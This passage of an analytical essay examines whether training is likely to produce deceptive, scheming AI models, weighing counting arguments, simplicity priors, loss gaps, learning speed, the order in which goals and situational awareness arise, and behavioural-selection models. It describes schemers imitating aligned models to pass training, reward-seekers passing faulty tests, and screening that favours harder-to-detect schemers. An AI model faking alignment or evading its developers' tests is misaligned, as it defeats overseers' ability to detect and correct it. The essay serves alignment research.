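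They tested the formula on 72 combinations of task and settings, with 11 training runs for each, and held out a fifth of the conditions from the fitting. The formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions for regression, agreed with their predictions 92% of the time for classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them for the urns. It also accounted for why networks trained on a moderate number of urns first learned to generalise to new urns, then lost this ability as they memorised the training urns. The simpler predictor had more weight at first because of its prior, until the evidence from the loss outweighed it.

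That evidence grew more slowly than the number of steps. If α were 0.5, 100 times as much training would give only 10 times as much evidence. In the notation of the tempered posterior, this means β falls as training goes on. Without α, the formula predicted memorising much too early. With a constant learning rate, many networks also levelled off before fully switching to memorising, as expected if noise limits βn. Gradually lowering the rate sometimes fixed this, but in one setting it worked with 500 warmup steps and failed with 5,000.

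This is the best evidence here that prior and loss can jointly predict what a network does before its loss stops falling. But Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks so that two known predictors explained nearly all of the network's behavior, and their formula does not cover the beginning of training, when neither predictor explains that behavior. They tested the formula only on sequences from urns or tasks used in training. Their measure of complexity is crude, and in three classification conditions they had to multiply the size of one program by five to get a good fit.

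The odds also differ from the kind that the arguments about deception require. In these experiments, a weight of 10% meant that the network's predictions were one tenth of the way towards memorising, rather than that one run in ten produced a memorising network.

### Counting after the change

The strict counting argument now requires either almost exactly equal losses or an enormous prior ratio. The table shows the loss gap, in nats per token, that would cancel various prior advantages of deceptive models. An advantage of 10 bits corresponds to roughly the factor of a thousand in the invented example of 30-bit and 35-bit goals, and 100 bits corresponds to Carlsmith's invented ratio of 2^100.

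| Prior advantage | β = 1, 30 trillion tokens | βn = 38 million | β = 1, 8 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 bits | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 43,000 bits | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0008 | 0.004 |

The last column represents a small fine-tuning dataset, where the prior comes mostly from the pretrained model and is much harder to overcome. If the network also fits the dataset almost exactly, the gap may shrink to nearly nothing. The strict argument is therefore weakest for long pretraining runs and stronger for fine-tuning, the stage that worries Hubinger more.

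Carlsmith points out that training can still select a model that fits the data worse if the inductive biases favour it enough, as scientists sometimes prefer a simpler theory to one that fits better. In the formula, this happens whenever the log prior odds in its favour exceed βnΔL. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that one can hold the biases fixed and ask which model gets the most reward, or hold the loss fixed and ask which model the biases favour most, and that these questions are equivalent if the constants are right. The constant here is βn, which sets how much weight the loss gets relative to the prior.

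Carlsmith is not convinced that the choice of view is irrelevant, and compares training to a buyer who searches very hard for the cheapest house but also has other, poorly understood tastes. Carlsmith would predict the buyer's choice from the price. That is good advice if βn is in the trillions, but if it is in the millions, the other tastes could easily determine which house the buyer chooses.

The hazy counting argument, which never required an exact fit, survives in a weaker form. There may still be many ways to be deceptive and do well in training, and no one has shown that all of them have a higher loss. But the number of deceptive goals is weaker evidence if a tiny difference in loss can cancel it. Anyone who relies on that number also needs a reason to expect that deceptive and non-deceptive models have nearly equal loss, or that βn is low.

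### Simplicity and extra reasoning

Simplicity can enter the formula through both the prior and the loss. Carlsmith distinguishes a bias towards simple models for their own sake, which belongs in the prior, from the benefit of a simple goal, which leaves more parameters free for other work and so lowers the loss of a network with limited capacity.

Carlsmith's estimates suggest that both effects are small. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, or about a million parameters per concept. A deceptive model needs these concepts too, at least to understand what its developers want, so it can save parameters only on the pointer that picks out one of them as its goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a pointer takes about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, the simplest deceptive goal would save at most about 50 parameters.

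The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much freeing those parameters would lower the loss. For a model with a trillion parameters, the loss from limited size is about 0.032 nats per token, and freeing a small fraction f of the parameters lowers it by about 0.011 × f. Freeing fifty parameters would therefore lower the loss by 6 × 10⁻¹³ nats per token. At β = 1, this adds up to 17 nats over 30 trillion tokens. A 50-bit advantage in the prior adds another 35 nats, giving deceptive models a total advantage of about 52 nats.

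Any extra reasoning counts against the deceptive model. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to act. It may also try to undermine its developers in the meantime, which Carlsmith considers much harder to do unnoticed. Suppose all this takes a million parameters. By the same formula, the loss rises by about 10⁻⁸ nats per token, or some 340,000 nats over the run, far more than the 52 nats from simplicity.

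Carlsmith also thinks that the disadvantage of extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, though perhaps neither matters much. But which one is larger depends on βn. With the GPT-2 figure of 38 million, the penalty for extra reasoning is only 0.4 nats, while the simpler goal's prior advantage is still 35 nats. With these invented sizes, the two are equal when βn is about 3 billion.

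The size of the simplicity advantage is also open to doubt. If training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, it might produce a model whose goal was to maximise hydrogen, even if hydrogen had never mattered in training. Carlsmith finds such predictions implausible. One could reply that goals which come up often in training are simpler for the model to adopt, but this would also favour the intended goal.

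### Imitation good enough to tie

A defender of the counting argument can reply that a capable deceptive model would imitate an aligned one well enough to match its loss. Carlsmith agrees that a schemer which makes no early attempt at sabotage can mostly act like a model that only wants reward. A spy on the Manhattan Project who only had to seem loyal could likewise do the same work as a loyal employee. If the deceptive and aligned models behave differently only in situations that never occur in training, their behaviour creates no gap in loss.

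How good the imitation has to be again depends on βn. At β = 1, a deceptive model with a prior advantage of 100 bits loses that advantage after 69 nats of extra loss over the whole run, or 5 nats on each of about 14 tokens out of 30 trillion. A skilled imitator might stay within that limit if its only mistakes were lapses in behaviour. But scheming also takes up capacity, and skill at imitation does not free it.

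The model could do less of this reasoning by storing the conclusion that it should do well in training, instead of working it out each time. Carlsmith notes that training might then keep the stored conclusion and remove the goal that led to it, which would leave a model that does well in training but no longer has a reason to scheme.

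## Arguments from the training process itself

A tempered posterior is a formula that real runs may not follow. One could instead start from the models that training actually produces. Let A stand for a complete training procedure, including the source of the data, the design of the network, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the stopping point. If developers ran A many times with different random seeds and data orders, they would get many final models, and

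P(deceptive | A) = the fraction of those runs that end in a deceptive model.

This fraction is defined whether or not any model fits the data. It needs no margin ε or strength β, and the schedule and stopping time need not go into a prior because they are already part of A. But it can't be calculated in advance by counting hypotheses, so finding it requires running the procedure many times or modeling how it works.

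If a fraction p of runs end in a deceptive model, the probability that n runs produce none is (1 − p)^n. At p = 25%, the probability that eleven runs produce none is about 4%. At p = 0.1%, developers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of producing at least one. They can't afford to train a leading model that often. They can train small models thousands of times, but small models may not be capable of scheming, and a capable schemer would try to pass whatever test the developers used to classify it.

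The fraction p also differs from a person's confidence that training will go wrong. If path dependence is low, nearly all runs of a procedure end in similar models, so p is close to 0 or 1, and an estimate such as Carlsmith's 25% mostly reflects uncertainty about which it is. Understanding one run well would then show a lot about the others. If path dependence is high, p could itself be 25%. Hubinger points out that in reinforcement learning, the same setup can do well in one run and learn almost nothing in another.

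### The area under the learning curve

Anyone who can't sample enough runs has to model the process, and one simple approach looks at how fast a network learns. In a single pass, the network predicts each batch before it trains on it, so its loss at that moment is a fair test. Adding up these losses over the whole run gives

S = Σ (total loss on batch t, using the parameters from just before the update on batch t).

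S is the area under the curve of loss against tokens. If two networks finish with the same loss, the one that learned faster has the smaller S.

The sum is also the length of a message. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a network. Alice sends Bob the data piece by piece, using a code based on the network's current predictions, so a well-predicted piece has a short code. After each piece, both make the same training update. By the end, Bob has all the data and an identical trained network, and the full message is S nats long.

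*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the area between the loss curve and the final loss to estimate how much information the network has absorbed. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough figure for a large run. The part of Chinchilla's loss due to limited training averaged about 0.119 nats per token over the run and ended at 0.075. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, the difference comes to 61 billion nats, or about 88 billion bits. That is 1.25 bits per parameter, and only about 2% of the whole message.

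This figure is probably too high. Finzi and colleagues call the method a heuristic, and its estimates are typically several times larger than those from a stricter method they also tried, although the two methods give mostly the same ranking of datasets by how much structure they contain. The Chinchilla formula also describes the final losses of complete runs, which differ from the losses partway through one run.

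Learning speed could matter far more than the number of hypotheses. Suppose two routes through training both lower the loss by 0.001 nats per token, but one does so a billion tokens sooner. Its summed loss is a million nats smaller, while a prior advantage of 100 bits equals only 69 nats.

Gradient descent never compares summed losses, however. Speed matters because the first mechanism to develop can remove the gradient that would have developed others. In the weather forecast example, the average gradient was q − 0.6, where q is the network's probability of "sunny". Once one mechanism has brought q to 0.6, the average gradient is zero, and a second mechanism that could have made the same prediction gets no push from the data. Mechanisms that help with many inputs also tend to develop first, because they lower the average loss more.

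### The guarantee for a Bayesian mixture

For one kind of learner, prior probability does limit the summed loss. A Bayesian mixture predicts with a weighted average of all its hypotheses, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. Its summed loss is exactly −ln Q(D), where

Q(D) = Σ P(h) P(D | h).

*On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) derives this equality from the rules of probability. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so Q(D) is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms gives, for every hypothesis h,

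summed loss of the mixture ≤ summed loss of h − ln P(h).

In the number game, "powers of two" had a prior of 0.12, so a mixture's total loss would be at most 2.1 nats higher than that of someone who knew that rule from the start, however many examples it saw. For "powers of two except 32", with a prior of 0.01, the limit is 4.6 nats. The bound holds even when no hypothesis fits the data exactly, and it also applies to hypotheses that give probabilities.

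A neural network has so many possible parameter settings that each one has a prior of practically zero, which makes the bound useless for any single setting. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, therefore use the total prior weight w of all settings whose predictions are close to the truth, with an average KL divergence of at most ε² per token. Over n tokens, the mixture's expected extra loss is at most

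nε² − ln w.

Feder and colleagues prove this by dropping all the other settings from the mixture, which can only raise its loss. In a large network, many settings compute nearly the same simple function, so simple functions have a high w and need little data. They use this to explain why networks with more parameters than examples can still generalise, assuming that the network can express the true distribution.

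Neither bound necessarily applies to gradient descent. A mixture keeps every hypothesis, so one that predicts badly at first can gain most of the weight later. Gradient descent trains a single network, which can only reach hypotheses that a series of small steps leads to. Feder and colleagues connect their result to practice through a noisy version of gradient descent that samples from the posterior, and they suggest averaging the predictions of several networks trained this way. Ordinary pretraining produces one network and may end well before reaching the steady state that such sampling requires.

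Limited computation is another obstacle. Suppose a short program turns a secret 128-bit key into a long string of bits. A mixture over all possible keys would have a total loss of at most 89 nats, because each key has a prior of 2^−128. But if the program is secure, no practical learner can distinguish the string from random bits, so the learner's loss stays at about 0.69 nats per bit however long it trains. Finzi and colleagues prove that such strings contain almost no structure that a learner with limited computation could use.

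They also found a milder case in an experiment where networks had to predict the result of applying a simple rule four times to a row of 32 bits, with h of the bits hidden. The networks reached the lowest possible loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if a network had to learn to try all 2^h possible rows and eliminate those that disagreed with the bits it had seen so far.

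Either a deceptive goal or an aligned one could have a high prior weight and still be hard for gradient descent to find. Estimating which is easier to find requires examining the steps gradient descent would take to reach each one.

### Knowledge of training against progress on the goal

Xu compares the steps by how much each improves performance. Early in training, a model has a proxy goal that only roughly matches the training objective, and small corrections to it bring large gains. As the match improves, the gains shrink. For example, a model trained to imitate what humans would say might instead try to say things that humans find reasonable. The two goals nearly always agree, so training rarely corrects the difference. Xu estimates that once a proxy agrees with the objective in 99% of cases, the benefit of improving it further is 99% smaller. The same applies to a model that points at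 the objective instead of copying it. If the objective is to protect swans and the pointer picks out only white ones, training can't correct it until a black swan appears in the training data.

Meanwhile, the model keeps learning about the world, including how training works, since some of the text it has to predict is about machine learning. Xu argues that once it has learned enough, most proxy goals give it a reason to act as if it had the intended goal. It then performs well whatever its goal is, so training stops correcting the goal. Xu compares this race to trying to give an alien baby human values before it grows up. In an invented numerical example, the model becomes deceptive at step 125, long before its pointer to the objective is good enough.

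Hubinger describes a similar process for the case of high path dependence. A model first learns proxies for what training rewards. In a video game, for example, it might learn to go right because the gold coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen. At some point, its world model captures what training rewards better than its proxies do. Gradient descent could use this knowledge by replacing the proxies with a pointer to it, but the pointer has to be exactly right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees, for instance, may follow a human instead of its mother. Gradient descent could instead make the proxies long-term. A model with the long-term goal of getting gold coins has a reason to use everything it knows to work out what training rewards and do it. Hubinger thinks this second change is simpler and brings larger gains.

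Stopping training early can prevent deception, but it can also leave the model with a less accurate goal. Suppose the share of cases in which the proxy is wrong starts at 100% and halves every 1,000 steps, and the model learns enough about training to scheme at step 5,000. If the run stops at step 3,000, the goal is wrong in one case in eight, but the model isn't deceptive. If the run continues to step 20,000, deception begins at step 5,000 and the goal stays wrong in one case in 32. An early stop prevents deception only if it comes before the model understands its situation, and a large pretraining run may pass that point well before its computing budget runs out.

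Early stopping also removes the pressure on a model to end up in one of Xu's three classes, because Xu derives that pressure by assuming the loss reaches zero. Training can end while the model still has a flawed proxy and belongs to none of the three.

Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could make Hubinger's change from short-term to long-term goals, since the gradient reflects only the effect of tiny changes. If a model comes to care about coins slightly further into the future, but not past the end of training, it still has no reason to play along with training. The benefit may appear only after a large change in the model's goals. Carlsmith does not rule out a gradual route, because a network has so many parameters to adjust.

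If gradient descent can make the change, Carlsmith gives the number of deceptive goals more weight than in the original counting argument, because with so many, one is likely to be close to whatever goal the model already has. But earlier training has also brought the model close to the intended goal. A model that wants round gold things in the current episode could come to want round gold things for ever, or to want gold coins in the current episode. Carlsmith does not think it is obvious which change is smaller.

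Carlsmith also allows that the route may not matter in the end. With enough further training, a model that started to scheme might gradually turn into one that wants reward for its own sake, because that model could skip the extra reasoning that scheming requires. The reverse might happen if training strongly favours simple goals. Either process would take time, so the earlier a run stops, the more its result depends on the route.

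### The case for the opposite order

Some critics think training would develop the prerequisites for deception in the wrong order for it to arise. One of them argues in the comments on *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* that a model starts out with no goal, rather than an unaligned one. Training examples that expose bad proxies can then correct the model before it has long-term goals or understands its situation. The critic sees little reason for long-term goals to appear, since they require sophisticated reasoning about the future and training rewards only the current task.

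In pretraining, the loss scores each prediction separately and the earlier tokens always come from the real text, so a model gains nothing by predicting one token badly to influence a later one. The network can compute information that will help it predict later tokens in the same document, but plans that reach beyond the document do not lower the loss.

A small formula shows why the order matters. Let a measure how far a model's goals extend into the future and b how well it understands its own training. Suppose that

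L = L₀ − c × a × b + k × a,

where c is the benefit of playing along and k is the cost of being distracted by the future. Gradient descent increases a only if cb is greater than k. At the start, when a and b are both zero, it pushes a down, and deception does nothing to increase b. The ingredients are useful only together, so neither one brings in the other.

Xu and Hubinger can reply that b grows anyway, because understanding machine learning helps to predict text about it. Once b passes k/c, longer-term goals start to lower the loss. But if Carlsmith's objection is correct, the formula is too favorable to their argument, because slightly longer-term goals bring no benefit and the product should be zero until a is large.

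Knowing about training in general is also different from knowing that one is being trained. Hubinger said in 2022 that language models knew about training in general but did not understand their own situation. Some fine-tuned models have since shown signs of recognising tests, so situational awareness can no longer be assumed to develop late.

The case for the opposite order in fine-tuning relies on the pretrained model already having concepts such as following instructions and avoiding harm. Training may therefore only have to connect the model's behaviour to those concepts, which could happen before it learns to pursue goals over months or years. If the model pursues a slightly wrong idea of what its developers want, it is not deceptive, because it cannot tell its own goal from theirs. Further training should then improve both its goal and its understanding of what they want.

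Another commenter on Xu's post starts from the same premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, expecting deception if a model already understands the objective and can reason well when it acquires its first real goal. The two commenters disagree about whether understanding the objective makes it the natural goal to adopt or just makes it easy to pretend to pursue. The answer may depend on whether the model already has some other goal when it learns what its developers want.

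The claim about pretraining is largely unaffected if training stops early, because it concerns the direction of each step rather than the end point. The claim about fine-tuning is more sensitive to early stopping, because it requires enough revealing examples between the point where the model understands the objective and the point where it acquires long-term goals, and a short run may not include them.

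### Selection by behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, covers some of the same ground without assuming a particular route. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that influences what it does. Reinforcement learning strengthens patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour and weakens others. The model predicts which patterns will influence the AI after training from two things:

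- how strongly the behaviour that a pattern causes leads training to strengthen it, which is its fitness;
- implicit priors, a broad category for everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely.

The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum reward. A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected. A schemer wants something it can get only by being selected, such as long-term power. An optimal kludge is a collection of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, which together produce the best behaviour in training.

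The motivation developers intend is usually less fit than any of these. If a test is wrong, an agent that wants to write correct code fails it, while one that wants reward passes. If training always selected the fittest behaviour, the intended motivation would survive only where the reward had no such flaws.

The essay, however, states that "AIs are unlikely to be trained to optimal behavior", so a less fit motivation can keep a lot of influence. Many models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying certain kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward. Suppose a pretrained model would try a particular trick once in a million attempts. In 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it never tries the trick, so training cannot reinforce it. In 10 million attempts, it almost certainly tries the trick several times.

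The model's author compares this to Bayesian inference, where we should expect a sample from the posterior rather than the hypothesis the data favour most. This resembles the tempered posterior, with fitness in place of loss. However, the trick in the example shows a difference, because a Bayesian learner would give weight to a strategy it had never tried.

Selection does not distinguish between the three fittest motivations, so the implicit priors alone determine which one appears. The essay's list of priors includes the familiar arguments about the number of possible schemers and the extra reasoning they must do. It adds that schemers and fitness-seekers may be simpler than kludges, because one goal covers every situation. The intended motivation may also be prominent in the pretraining text or in documents that describe how the AI should behave.

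Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up, suggests that a schemer's reasoning about when not to seek reward may gradually disappear if it isn't useful in training, which would leave a fitness-seeker.

A commenter on the original essay objected that counting arguments are invalid unless they are grounded in the prior of neural networks. The objection is serious because the essay relies on priors where selection leaves the answer open. It includes the number of possible schemers among those priors without showing that networks are more likely to produce a motivation that comes in many versions. Belrose and Pope made a similar complaint about counting functions. The behavioural selection model therefore still needs a prior over networks to choose among motivations that produce the same behaviour, even though it drops the assumption that training reaches the best possible behaviour.

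Another commenter argued that speed should be treated as part of selection, since slow reasoning should matter only if it lowers reward. The author partly agreed, but replied that a network can perform only a limited number of sequential steps when computing a token, which restricts some kinds of reasoning regardless of the reward.

Developers also select among finished models. They test each one, reject those that look misaligned and train again, so the procedure A should include their decisions. Suppose 60 runs out of 100 produce the intended motivation, 30 a reward-seeker and 10 a schemer. Tests that catch 90% of the reward-seekers but only 10% of the schemers leave 60 models with the intended motivation, 3 reward-seekers and 9 schemers. The share of misaligned models falls from 40% to 17%, but the share of schemers rises from 10% to 12.5%. Redwood Research warns that removing easily noticed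 misaligned models can favour those that are harder to notice.

The author concedes that strong path dependence would make the behavioural selection model much less useful. An AI caught cheating a few times early on might never try a subtler version that would have gone unpunished, and a fixed diagram of causes and rewards would not capture this. In a 2026 clarification, the author added that the behavioural selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection could change what it wants, which might be the main cause of its motivations. AIs that share memories or keep learning could also change during use, so the fraction that are deceptive might be different some months after training ends.
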